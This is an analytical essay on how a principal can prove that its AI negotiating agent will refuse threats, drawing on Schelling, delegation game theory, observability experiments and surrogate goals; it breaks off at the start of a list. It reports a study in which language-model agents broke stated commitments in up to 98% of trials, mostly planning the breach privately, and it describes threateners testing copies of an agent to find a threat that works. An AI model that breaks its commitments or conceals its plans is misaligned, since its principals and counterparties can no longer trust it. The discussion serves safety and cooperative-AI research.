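# How a principal can prove to others that its AI delegate will not give in to threats

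## What a credible refusal is and why it must be seen

Companies and individuals increasingly let AI agents buy, sell, negotiate and answer mail on their behalf. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The agent is the delegate, which includes the model, its instructions, the code around it and the tools it can use. Anyone who deals with the delegate is a counterparty, and a counterparty that makes or considers making a threat is a threatener.

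An AI delegate that can pay, sign or hand over data can be pressured into doing so. To prevent this, its principal may give it a refusal policy, which forbids conceding anything to a threat, whether money, access, information or a change of conduct, even when refusing would do more immediate harm. The policy is meant to leave threateners with nothing to gain. But threateners act on what they believe about the delegate, so the policy can't influence whether they make a threat unless they know about it and believe the delegate will follow it.

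*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, distinguishes commitment from credibility. An actor makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action, so that going back is impossible or would leave it worse off. The commitment is credible when other actors believe that it will follow through. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not abuse a decisive lead in AI, also defines credibility by what adversaries believe, but it counts a mere pledge as a commitment. The stricter definition is more useful here because it separates whether a delegate is bound to refuse threats from whether others believe it will. Others may doubt a delegate that is firmly bound to refuse, or expect refusal from one that would give in at once.

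### Threats, warnings, prices and offers

A delegate that refused every unwelcome proposal would be a poor negotiator, because many such proposals are not threats. Someone making an offer promises a benefit for agreeing, while someone making a threat promises harm for refusing. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) added that the threatener must claim it will do something it would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat, because he would rather not shoot. If he says he will call the police, he is giving what Schelling called a "warning", since he would want to call them anyway.

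Prices are harder to classify, because a high price can feel like a threat to the person paying it. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, describes a dispute about this between the philosophers Robert Nozick and Harry Frankfurt. Nozick held that someone makes a threat when they propose to attach worse consequences to an action than it would have in the normal course of events. Frankfurt replied that this baseline is often unstable. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he has only made them a worse offer.

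Schelling's condition suggests testing a refusal policy by asking whether the counterparty would still do the harmful thing if the delegate had no power to concede. The merchant would still keep his goods, because he prefers that to selling them too cheaply, and the householder would still ring the police. An extortionist would have no reason to go to the trouble and expense. Refusal can prevent the harm only in the extortionist's case, so "threat" here means an announcement that one will harm the target unless it complies, where the harm would not otherwise be worth doing. Real cases can be mixed. A thief who holds stolen data may be able to sell it if the victim does not pay, and to the extent that the sale is profitable in itself, a visible policy of refusal will not prevent it.

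### Why a target gains by being unable to yield

A bargainer can gain by making some of his own options worse. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained this with the sale of a house. A buyer values the house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, and a seller who understands this can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling added that the device is "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the seller can see and understand it.

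The same reasoning applies to protecting people against threats, and Schelling collected everyday examples. Some trucks carried signs announcing that the driver did not control the alarm and the lock. Time locks on bank vaults protect bank staff in much the same way. A police officer who writes a car's licence number on a numbered, unerasable ticket before speaking to the driver can no longer back down. The secret ballot prevents a voter from proving how he voted, which makes it useless to intimidate him. The truck is the example closest to an AI delegate. Without the sign, the lock would still save the cargo, but a robber might hurt the driver before finding out that the driver could not open it.

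A target that can still yield when threatened will usually want to, because the demand is typically smaller than the threatened harm. Refusing might deter other people later, but it does nothing about the current threat. A target that resolved in calm conditions to refuse will therefore be tempted to give in, and threateners can work this out.

The threatener has to bind itself too, because by definition it would rather not carry out the threat. It can do so by staking its reputation, for instance, or by handing the matter to an agent whose pay depends on following through. If the target has visibly bound itself first, a threat can only cause damage that neither side wants, so the threatener has reason not to make one. Schelling advised the target to show disbelief or stubbornness before the threat is made, since doing so is too late once the threatener is bound.

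### A demand for 100

Suppose that a delegate handles payments for a company, and a threatener demands 100, saying it will take down the company's website if it isn't paid. Sending the demand costs the threatener nothing, but the attack would cost it 20 and the company 300. If the threatener were free to choose after the delegate refused, it would keep its 20 and not attack. The example therefore assumes that it has committed itself to attacking, perhaps because other victims are watching or because it has set the attack to start automatically.

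| The delegate | What the threatener believes | What happens | Principal | Threatener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yields | it yields | demand, then payment | −100 | +100 |
| refuses | it refuses | no demand | 0 | 0 |
| refuses | it yields | demand, refusal, attack | −300 | −20 |

The delegate behaves identically in the last two rows, and the principal's result differs by 300. The refusal that nobody knew about is also worse than yielding, by 200. So a company that quietly instructs its agent never to pay, and tells no one, has chosen the worst row in the table. (Real threateners are rarely certain either way, and there is some probability of refusal, short of certainty, at which the demand stops paying.)

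Schelling described the same problem in riot control. Troops who do not speak the local language are hard to intimidate, but only if the rioters realise that the troops cannot understand their threats. Otherwise the rioters may make a threat and then have to carry it out, which leaves both sides worse off. He suggested that the soldiers look impassive and catch no one's eye.

A single refusal can bring later benefits if other threateners hear of it. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a state that will not negotiate with terrorists. It may sacrifice some lives but save more in the long run through its reputation. In the running example, the unseen refusal costs 200 more than payment would have, so it breaks even once it averts two later demands that the delegate would have paid. But victims and attackers may both have reasons to keep the refusal quiet.

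The threatener should welcome proof up to a point, since knowing the truth saves it 20. But a principal whose delegate would yield also gains from a reputation for refusing, because it then loses nothing instead of 100. Both kinds of principal will therefore announce that their agents never give in, and the threatener learns very little from an announcement that either can make so easily. Schelling concluded that communicating a commitment takes evidence as well as words. For example, a signed cheque can be sent by post, but nobody can prove over the telephone that it is signed. He therefore advised the house buyer to make his claim true and then show it, since a true claim is easier to prove than a false one.

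The threatener can, however, decline to look at the proof. Schelling pointed out that a party known to be out of reach of messages has an advantage, because the other side's commitment cannot deter it. A threatener that routinely ignored all proofs would sometimes lose 20 when it faced a delegate that really does refuse. It might accept that loss if its habit persuaded enough principals that binding their delegates was pointless.

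### Four things the threatener must believe

A threatener must believe four things before it will act on a delegate's refusal: that the refusal policy exists, that the system it is dealing with runs that policy, that the system will follow the policy under pressure, and that the principal cannot undo it. Each needs its own kind of evidence, and good evidence for three of them will do little to convince a threatener that strongly doubts the fourth.

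The policy's existence is the easiest thing to show, because the principal can publish it, but the wording still matters. Schelling observed that any loophole the other side can see weakens a commitment, and that a clever opponent will help a wavering party interpret its principles so that they allow a moderate concession. A rule against "unreasonable" payments lets a threatener argue that its demand is reasonable. Schelling also thought that commitments to a principle hold better than commitments to a number, because there is no obvious reason why a figure such as $2.07 should not become $2.02. This is a reason to prefer a flat rule against paying in response to threats to a ceiling on how much the delegate may pay.

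A published policy may be genuine and still have no connection to the software that answers the threatener's message. Hammond and colleagues warn that those who deploy agents might claim to be running one kind of agent while using another. The equivalent problem with a human negotiator would be an impostor, which is fairly rare. But when a service is reached over the internet, the counterparty normally sees only the replies, not which agent is producing them.

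Even when the right system is running with the right instructions, it may not follow them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this the specification-execution gap: a principal may have committed to fair dealing, but whether the commitment holds depends on the agent's interpretation when it acts. Experiments suggest the gap can be wide. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested three language models in six repeated games in which the agents stated commitments and then chose their moves. Every model ranged from almost never breaking its commitments to almost always breaking them, depending on the game. In a game called Diners, groups of five agents running on a Llama model broke them in 98.4% of trials, and groups running on a GPT model in 96.7%. In the games with the most broken commitments, over 90% of the breaches already appeared in the agents' private plans, so most were not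 decided during play.

These were ordinary strategic games without threats, and the agents announced their own commitments rather than following a rule set by a principal. The figures therefore don't directly measure how often a delegate would abandon a refusal policy. But adherence to a refusal policy probably also depends on the situation. If the same model can be reliable in one game and very unreliable in another, a threatener has little reason to infer from a delegate's good conduct in routine business that it will hold out against a large threat. The same doubt applies to policies other than outright refusal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies agents with an added goal, meant to draw threats towards something less harmful. The counterparty still has to trust that the agent really cares about that goal.

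Finally, the threatener must believe that the principal will not overrule the agent. In Schelling's house sale, the seller could find the person who took the buyer's bet and offer a modest sum to have the buyer released from it, so the commitment only moved the negotiation elsewhere. A bargaining agent with fixed instructions has the same weakness if the threatener can call the principal, who can avoid a loss of 300 by paying 100. In Schelling's examples of effective delegation, the instructions cannot be changed in time, because the messenger has travelled too far to receive new orders or the legislature that set the terms will not meet again soon enough. Hammond and colleagues argue that some AI commitments may likewise be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene. They regard this as a danger as well as an advantage, since it rewards people for removing themselves from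 decisions where a mistake could be severe.

A principal may gain no advantage from being firmly bound if outsiders cannot tell. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies a related case, in which the principal makes promises instead of refusing threats. A borrower offers an interest rate, an investor decides how much to lend, and the borrower then either repays or lets a court seize her endowment. A larger endowment makes default less tempting, so its size measures her power to commit. In Li's formulas, a borrower whose endowment is known to be 0.75 attracts an investment of 0.5 and earns 0.25, while one whose endowment is known to be 0.39 attracts 0.3 and earns 0.21. If endowments are private and both types of borrower exist, each attracts 0.3 and earns 0.21, however common the better-endowed type is.

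The result depends on a restriction on what the investor may infer from unexpected offers, and Li notes that earlier models of long-running relationships led to the opposite conclusion. It also does not transfer directly to threats. A threatener weighs the chance of meeting a refusal, so a population with many firmly bound principals gives some protection even to those the threatener cannot identify. Still, Li's practical lesson for lending, that disclosure helps only when it rules out the worst case, may apply to threats. If so, a certificate showing that a principal has made a serious effort to bind itself would matter less than one showing that it cannot reverse the policy at will.

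### What changes when the delegate is software

People used delegation to make commitments long before AI. Schelling mentions insurance companies, which can resist threats better than their customers because their incentives differ. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists delegation alongside reputation, contracts and hardware as commitment devices. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents could use existing human arrangements, such as escrow and legal contracts, or devices built specially for agents. The same devices would also help a threatener commit to its threats. Software differs from a human agent in four ways that affect whether others believe a refusal.

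An AI delegate can be copied. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can spread the cost of producing one AI system over millions of instances. A proof about one copy could then apply to every identical copy, whereas an insurance company can't prove something about all its staff by proving it about one employee. The copies would also share any weakness, so a threatener that found wording that makes one copy pay could use it on the rest.

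Others can also read an AI delegate's code, at least in theory. Game theorists have shown that agents able to inspect each other's code can reach agreements that agents relying on trust cannot. Hammond and colleagues add that this kind of transparency has not yet been put to practical use. The obstacle for language models is that their behaviour depends mostly on a very large collection of numbers, and having those numbers is not enough to understand what a model will do when someone threatens it.

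If reading the system's code doesn't show how it will behave, one can run it on any number of trial inputs, before deployment or before a particular negotiation. A threatener could make a thousand invented threats to a copy of the delegate and watch it refuse them all, which would be far better evidence than any human negotiator's word. But the threatener could also use those trials to look for a threat that works. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the general strategy, in which an agent finds a flaw in its counterpart and builds its approach around it, and considers it most viable where one side is more capable than the other. Free access for testing therefore carries both benefits and risks for a principal whose delegate is firm in most cases but not all.

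Finally, the principal can alter software in secret. Schelling's messenger was hard to recall because he was far away. A principal can rewrite its delegate's instructions in seconds from anywhere, put a different model behind the same address, or add a line of code that approves a payment, and the threatener would see no difference until the money arrived. Copying, reading and trial runs give evidence only about the version examined at the time. Unless something ties that version to the system that will receive the threat, and stops the principal from replacing it before then, the threatener must rely on the principal's word.

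## Work out how sure the counterparty must be

A principal only has to make its delegate's refusal seem likely enough to a threatener that the threat isn't worth making. The probability needed depends on what the threatener stands to gain and lose.

### The deterrence threshold

Let D be what the threatener gains if the delegate concedes, c what it costs to carry out the threat after a refusal, and k what it costs to make the threat in the first place. Let p be the probability, in the threatener's eyes, that the delegate will refuse. With probability 1 − p the threatener collects D. With probability p it has to carry out the threat and loses c. It pays k either way, so its expected profit is

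(1 − p)D − pc − k.

Making no threat earns nothing, so the threat stops paying once this falls below zero, which happens when

p > (D − k)/(D + c).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. In the running example, D is 100, c is 20 and k is 0, so the threshold is 100/120, or about 0.83. To be deterred, the threatener has to believe that more than five in six delegates like this one would refuse. If finding the target and sending the demand costs the threatener 10, the threshold falls to 90/120, or 0.75.

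Both figures assume, as the example did, that the threatener has bound itself to attack after a refusal. If it can drop a refused threat for free, a refusal costs it only what it spent on making the threat, which amounts to setting c to zero. With k at 10 the threshold then rises to 0.90. With k at zero as well, nothing short of certainty will stop the demand, because the threatener loses nothing by asking. (Refusing such a demand also costs the principal nothing, so a high threshold isn't always bad news.)

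The formula doesn't include the principal's own loss from the attack, which is 300 in the example. This loss matters only because it can affect p, since a threatener may find it hard to believe that a company would accept a loss of 300 to avoid paying 100.

Other threateners have very different thresholds:

| Threatener | D | c | k | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running example | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.83 |
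| Pays 10 to make the demand | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Pays 10, can drop a refused threat for free | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Loses 100 if it has to attack | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Expects to come back for two more payments | 300 | 20 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Pays 10, can sell stolen data for 5 after a refusal | 100 | −5 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Can repeat a successful threat on 1,000 identical delegates | 100,000 | 20 | 0 | 0.9998 |

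A larger prize raises the threshold, and D has to include everything the threatener expects to follow from the first concession. Higher costs lower the threshold, so when they are high, even a moderate suspicion that the delegate will refuse is enough to deter an attack. For the data thief, c is negative because carrying out the threat earns it something. If the sale brought in 10 or more, the threshold would reach 1 and no belief about the delegate would deter the thief.

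The figure for identical delegates assumes that wording that makes one copy give in will work on them all. The threatener tries one copy first. If that copy refuses, the threatener carries out a single attack, loses 20 and stops. If it pays, the threatener goes on to the other 999. The figure is crude, since someone would probably notice the weakness well before the thousandth payment. Still, a proof that covers every copy of a delegate may have to be much stronger than a proof about a single one.

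The threatener also chooses how much to demand. If the delegate is equally likely to refuse any sum, asking for less earns the threatener less. Suppose instead that the threatener thinks the delegate has an 85% chance of refusing a demand for 100 but only a 60% chance of refusing a demand for 50. The larger demand then loses the threatener 2 on average, while the smaller one earns it 8. The threshold for deterring the smaller demand is lower, at 50/70 or 0.71, but the threatener's 60% estimate is still below it. A principal whose delegate seems likely to pay small sums will therefore receive small demands, which is another reason to prefer a flat rule.

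A principal usually can't tell who will threaten it, so it has no single threshold to aim for. Threateners differ in their costs, their prizes and what they have heard about the delegate. Evidence that makes most of them 85% sure the delegate will refuse will stop the threatener in the running example, but not the one that can drop its threat for free. If each refused demand costs the principal 300 and each payment costs 100, always refusing beats always paying only when the policy deters more than two thirds of those who would otherwise make demands.

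Moderate doubts also add up. If a threatener is 95% sure of each of the four things it must believe about a refusal, and its doubts are independent, it is only 81% sure of all four, which falls just short of 0.83. It would need to be nearly 96% sure of each. (The delegate might of course refuse for some other reason, which would help a little.)

### What hidden instructions achieve

Suppose now that the threatener knows it faces a delegate but cannot see the delegate's instructions. Economists have studied this situation with human agents, such as managers and lawyers, whose pay contracts outsiders cannot read. An AI delegate's instructions take the place of the contract.

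Katz (1991) argued in *Game-Playing Agents* that, in terms of Nash equilibria, a hidden contract generally can't commit the principal to anything. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. If the outsider can't see the contract, rewriting it won't change what the outsider does. The principal may as well choose a contract that makes the delegate respond best to the outsider's expected move. The principal would have chosen the same response in person, so hidden contracts add no outcomes that the principal couldn't have reached alone. For instance, a company that expects the demand in the running example does better by secretly telling its agent to pay.

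Katz said this holds only if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. He thought these conditions typically fail in practice. When they fail, a term that the principal included for ordinary reasons, such as sharing risk, may commit the agent as a side effect. Something similar could happen with AI delegates. A company that limits its agent's spending to contain the damage from errors also makes the agent less able to pay a large demand, and a threatener that knows such limits are common might guess this without seeing the settings.

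Katz's result also leaves open the possibility that a hidden contract, although it can't create new Nash equilibria, could sustain one that game theorists normally rule out. This matters for threats because the running example has two Nash equilibria, and the second is of this kind. In the first, the threatener makes the demand and the delegate pays. In the second, the threatener makes no demand because it expects the delegate to refuse, so the principal loses nothing by instructing the delegate to refuse. Game theorists normally rule out the second equilibrium when the principal decides for itself, because a principal that did receive a demand would rather pay. They require equilibria to be subgame perfect, which means that each player's plan must be in its interest at every point the game could reach, including points nobody expects it to reach.

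*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) uses an ultimatum game as an example. A proposer makes one offer, which a responder accepts or rejects. The proposer can make a low offer, which gives him $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses those amounts. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will take $1 rather than nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer.

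The responder may instead hire a delegate under one of two contracts. The tough contract pays the delegate only if it rejects a low offer or accepts a high one. The weak contract pays it for accepting either offer. Hiring costs money, but Koçkesen and Ok assume it costs less than the $4 the responder stands to gain. If the proposer could read the contract, the responder would choose the tough one and the proposer would make the high offer.

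Suppose the proposer can't read the contract, and let q be the probability he assigns to its being tough. A high offer earns him $1, because the delegate accepts it under either contract. A low offer earns him $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, or $5(1 − q) on average. The high offer is at least as good only if q is 4/5 or more. Compared with the high offer, the low offer gains him $4 if the delegate accepts and loses him $1 if it refuses, so the deterrence threshold is also 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5.

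Whether proposers trust or doubt that a delegate's hidden contract is tough, their belief can sustain itself. If they think the contract is tough with a probability of at least 4/5, they make high offers, and responders gain by hiring delegates and giving them tough contracts. If they would put the probability at 4/5 or less, they can keep making low offers, and responders then have no reason to hire a delegate. So the hidden contract works if proposers expect it to, but the theory so far gives them no reason to expect that.

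Koçkesen and Ok think that a proposer who unexpectedly meets a delegate should conclude that its contract is tough. A responder who pays for a delegate and then gives it a weak contract has wasted his money, since he could have accepted the low offer himself. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction, in which the observer treats a surprising move as deliberate and looks for a plan that would explain it. Koçkesen and Ok use a closely related rule about beliefs to prove a general version. Suppose the game has a Nash equilibrium that the principal prefers to the outcome of playing in person, and in which the outsider would act in its own interest at every point. Then, if hiring is cheap enough, the principal will always hire a delegate and gain by it, even though nobody else sees the contract.

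This is a clever argument, but I doubt it helps the owner of an ordinary AI agent much.

Koçkesen and Ok assume that the delegate has no special knowledge and saves the principal no effort, so the only reason to hire it is strategic. But companies use AI agents because they are quick and cheap. If one company in ten adopted its agent partly to resist threats, a threatener that meets an agent should assign a probability of roughly 0.1 to refusal, far below 0.83. An expense that makes sense only if the principal intends to refuse would be much better evidence than the use of an agent.

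The argument has other weak points. It assumes that the principal and delegate cannot renegotiate the contract once the game has begun. Koçkesen and Ok also mention that a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues, which used a different game, found mixed support for forward induction. And the favourable equilibrium in the ultimatum example fails another standard test, which repeatedly eliminates strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. The equilibrium passes if the proposer has any chance, however small, of seeing the contract.

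The chance of being seen is also one of three conditions in *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997), which describes situations in which hidden delegation benefits the principal. The other two are whether the game may be repeated and whether the delegation is "incentive" or "instructive". Under incentive delegation, the principal sets a pay scheme and the agent does what pays best. Under instructive delegation, the agent must follow a strategy the principal gives it. An AI delegate with a refusal policy is closer to the instructive kind, at least in principle, so the results of Koçkesen and Ok, who study pay schemes, apply to it only by analogy.

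Outcomes are even harder to predict when both sides can use delegates. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* extends the analysis to games where each player can sign a hidden contract. Any Nash equilibrium of the original game that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves can then be an equilibrium of the game with delegates. Some of these outcomes are better for both players than the one they would reach without delegates. But with so many possible outcomes, a threatener can't infer from theory alone what another party's hidden instructions are likely to be.

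### When the evidence is slightly unreliable

Threateners will often judge a commitment by evidence, such as a certificate or a test report, that is usually but not always accurate. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that a commitment that is valuable when others observe it perfectly may be worth nothing when they observe it with 99% accuracy.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, built a small game to test this. A leader decides whether to commit, and a follower then decides whether to give way. Each cell shows the leader's payoff first, in German marks:

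| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader commits | 4.80 / 2.40 | 1.60 / 0.80 |
| Leader does not commit | 6.40 / 3.20 | 3.20 / 4.80 |

The leader earns more by not committing, whatever the follower does. But the follower does best to give way after seeing a commitment and to stand firm after seeing none. If the follower observes perfectly, the leader therefore commits and earns 4.80 instead of 3.20.

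Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If she is sure the leader has committed, she will treat any report that he hasn't as an error and give way. The leader can then skip the commitment and earn 6.40. She can foresee this, so she can't be sure he has committed. If she is sure he hasn't, she ignores reports that he has, and he has no reason to commit. This second case is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises, however small the error rate.

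The same reasoning would undermine a refusal policy that costs something to maintain, say 5 for inspections. A threatener certain that the principal had bound its delegate would dismiss a bad inspection report as a mistake and make no threat, so the principal could stop paying for the binding. If binding were free, the principal would gain nothing by dropping it, and the argument would not apply.

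In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), van Damme and Hurkens replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring strategies in which players randomise. If players can randomise, the game also has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. In Huck and Müller's version with a 10% error rate, the leader commits 90% of the time. The follower always gives way after a report of commitment, and 37.5% of the time after a report of no commitment. Because the leader sometimes fails to commit, a report of no commitment is as likely to be true as false, so the follower has reason to take it seriously. As the error rate shrinks, the leader's probability of committing approaches 1.

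This applies to AI delegates even if nobody tosses coins. Only some principals will have bound their delegates, and a threatener that can't tell which in advance has good reason to read the evidence. How accurate the evidence must be depends on how common bound delegates are. If half are bound, a report that is right 90% of the time raises the threatener's belief that it faces a bound delegate from 0.50 to 0.90, which is enough in the running example. If only one in five is bound, the same report raises that belief from 0.20 to 0.69, which isn't enough. In that case, a report that is right 99% of the time would raise it to 0.96, while an announcement that both kinds of principal make equally often would leave it at 0.20.

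Other theoretical work suggests that small errors in observing a commitment need not destroy its value. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that, in all but special cases, small errors leave at least one subgame perfect outcome of the error-free game approximately achievable. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studied contests in which the second mover can pay for a more precise signal, and found an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. This setting is closer to that of a threatener deciding how carefully to inspect a delegate, although the result concerns contests rather than threats.

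Huck and Müller ran their game at Humboldt University in Berlin, with 40 economics students in each of three groups. Reports of the leader's decision were always right in one group, wrong 1% of the time in another and wrong 10% of the time in the third. Each student played five rounds, never meeting the same opponent twice. In the groups with errors, the leader put his decision inside an envelope and drew a numbered chip, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true or the false decision on the outside. After choosing, followers opened the envelope, so they learned how far they could trust the reports.

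| Error rate | Leaders who committed in the first round | In the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, separate group playing ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell's argument implies. Followers mostly took the report at face value. In the games with errors, those who read that the leader had committed stood firm in only 16 of 212 cases, or 7.5%, compared with 10.4% when the reports were always right. Leaders learned that committing paid. (The decline in the group without errors may have come from boredom. Huck and Müller thought that some students were changing their moves just to do something different.)

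The first rounds are less encouraging for principals. With a 10% error rate, most leaders initially didn't think committing was worthwhile, and they changed their minds only after playing and seeing the results. A threatener faced with a new kind of certificate for AI agents has no such experience, and it may not find out quickly whether the certificate was right. The errors in the experiment were also random, drawn from an urn at a rate everyone knew. A principal with a weak delegate would try to cause errors in its favour, and the threatener would have to guess how often it succeeds.

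### How people treat delegates in experiments

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, ran an ultimatum experiment in which either the proposer or the responder could act through a delegate. They varied whether the other side could see the delegate's pay scheme. When the responder's delegate had a hidden pay scheme, the responder's share fell, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a low offer. This is the opposite of what Koçkesen and Ok's argument implies, which is that people should expect a delegate with hidden instructions to be tough.

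The responder is in the principal's position here, since it has to turn down a bad proposal. So the experiment supports a stronger warning than Katz's. Hidden instructions may fail to help, and the mere presence of a delegate may invite worse treatment. But the proposer's share rose when he used a delegate, whether delegation was compulsory or optional. Fershtman and Gneezy point out that he wasn't using the delegate to commit himself, so something else must explain the gain. Finding that AI delegates get better deals therefore wouldn't be enough to show that others believed the delegates were committed.

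Researchers have begun to study language models as delegates in the same game. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examines what people expect of a model that acts for someone else. In one scenario, a participant has a language model propose how to split $10 with another participant, who can accept or reject the offer. The model makes the offer in this scenario, whereas a refusal policy concerns what a delegate will turn down.

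A closer test of such a policy would put the model in the responder's place. Experimenters would give every group the same delegate, tell one group nothing about its instructions, tell a second that it refuses all threats, and let a third verify that it does. Comparing the number of threats across the groups would show how much of the effect came from the announcement and how much from the ability to verify it.

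*Lying about Delegation* (2015) describes an ultimatum game in which the proposer could hand the decision to a third party and send the responder an unverifiable message saying whether he had done so. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves but claimed to have delegated it. A threatener that hears "the agent decides, and I can't overrule it" and can't verify it has similar grounds for suspicion.

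Committing to a refusal policy also makes sense only if the principal expects counterparties to respond once they know about it. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms chose how to pay their managers. They could reward profit alone or add a bonus for sales, which in theory makes a manager compete more aggressively and gives the owner an advantage. Owners rarely chose the bonus, and they were right not to, because managers didn't behave as the theory predicts when the two firms' contracts differed. A refusal policy would likewise be unprofitable if threateners made demands without considering whether the delegate would refuse.

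Delegation may nevertheless make principals steadier than outsiders suppose. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people acted through agents they had programmed beforehand. In some of these, a group had to reach a shared target to avoid a collective loss. Programming an agent in advance seemed to commit people, because it kept them from changing course in response to others. Even when participants could revise the program, they kept aiming for the target, and a bad first round appeared to affect them less than it affected people playing in person. These were cooperative problems without threats, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather have played themselves. But if the same holds under threat, a principal could have a delegate that stands firm while threateners expect it to give in, the combination that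 costs 300 in the running example.

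## Choose a policy: refuse outright or redirect the threat

A principal can have its delegate refuse every threat, or have it draw threats towards something harmless so that less is lost if a threat is carried out. Threateners must be able to check either policy. For outright refusal, this first requires a rule that threateners and the delegate will interpret the same way.

### Drafting a refusal rule

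Schelling's test, whether the counterparty would still do the harmful thing if the delegate could not concede, makes a good definition but a poor instruction. The answer depends on the counterparty's motives, which nobody else can see. A threatener trying to predict the delegate needs a rule based on facts that both sides can look up, such as the contracts in force and the wording of the demand. A draft clause might read:

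> The delegate will give up nothing in response to a threat. A threat is any statement that the counterparty will cause the principal a loss unless the delegate complies. Loss is measured against the principal's position under its contracts and the law just before the statement. A statement is not a threat if the only loss would come from the counterparty (a) declining to make new agreements or changing its price for them, or (b) bringing a claim before a court or public authority, provided the counterparty asks for no more than the claim seeks. If it is unclear whether either exception applies, the statement counts as a threat, but the delegate may accept any terms that were open to it before the statement.

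The baseline covers the merchant case that Nozick and Frankfurt disagreed about. A supplier that says "pay 20% more or we stop delivering" is making a threat if it says this during a fixed-price contract, but quoting a new price if the contract has ended.

| What the counterparty says it will do | Schelling's test | The draft clause |
|---|---|---|
| Charge more when the contract ends | Not a threat | Not a threat, under (a) |
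| Sue over an unpaid invoice | Not a threat, if it would sue anyway | Not a threat, under (b) |
| Take down the website unless paid 100 | Threat | Threat |
| Report the company to a regulator unless given a contract | Threat, if it would not otherwise bother | Threat, since a contract is more than the claim seeks |
| Open a rival shop nearby unless given a discount | Depends on whether the shop would be profitable | Threat, since neither exception applies |

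The last row resembles an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, which gives its models a list of threats worth giving in to. The list includes a competitor who wants a 15% discount for staying out of the city and an employee who will join a rival firm unless he gets a raise. Under the draft clause, if the employee is free to leave, he is only naming his price for staying, not making a threat. Careful readers can evidently mean different things by "threat", so a principal should publish worked examples along with its rule.

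The clause would be too broad without its exceptions. The delegate would have to refuse a supplier that won't deliver until it is paid, a customer who will go elsewhere without a discount, and a tax office that charges a penalty for late payment. The principal would soon have to overrule it, and everyone who saw this would learn that the principal doesn't always stick to the policy.

The policy would be too narrow if it covered only demands for money backed by a crime. A threatener could then ask for a customer list instead, or threaten to publish something true but embarrassing. The draft also has a gap, because exception (a) lets through some demands that count as threats under Schelling's test. For example, a large online marketplace could tell a small seller that it will not renew their agreement unless the seller hands over its data. This is a threat under that test if the marketplace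 would lose money by dropping the seller. To close the gap, the delegate would have to judge the marketplace's motives, and outsiders could no longer predict the delegate's answer.

Treating doubtful cases as threats will lose the principal some good deals. The principal could save those deals by having the delegate refer doubtful cases to a person, but threateners would then try to make every demand look doubtful to reach someone who can give in. The clause limits the losses by letting the delegate accept any terms it could have had before the statement.

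A program that blocks forbidden payments can enforce part of such a rule, but something still has to recognise the threat. Baumann noted in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) that threats are quite difficult to distinguish from trade that benefits both sides. In the language-model experiment, the researchers split this task into short questions, such as whether the text contains a coercive threat and whose money is at stake. Some models still took "burning money" to mean wasting it until the researchers clarified their prompts.

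### The threats that still come

No matter how good the rule is, some threateners will not have heard of it or will misjudge the evidence for it. Others will send the same message to thousands of companies without checking any of them. If the delegate refuses outright, the principal loses the full 300 each time someone makes one of these mistakes.

Baumann points out that a refusal policy may have another drawback. Because it makes threats less profitable, threateners may want to punish principals who adopt it, to discourage others. The punishment would fall on things the principal really cares about. Baumann doesn't consider this a decisive argument against refusal, but it led him to look for a policy that takes nothing away from the threatener.

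### Surrogate goals

*Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a research list from the Center on Long-Term Risk, credits the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann's post named it. In his example, Alice fears death threats, so she changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who wants her money can now threaten to make the sphere. She may still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, nobody dies.

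Applied to the demand for 100, the scheme has five steps:

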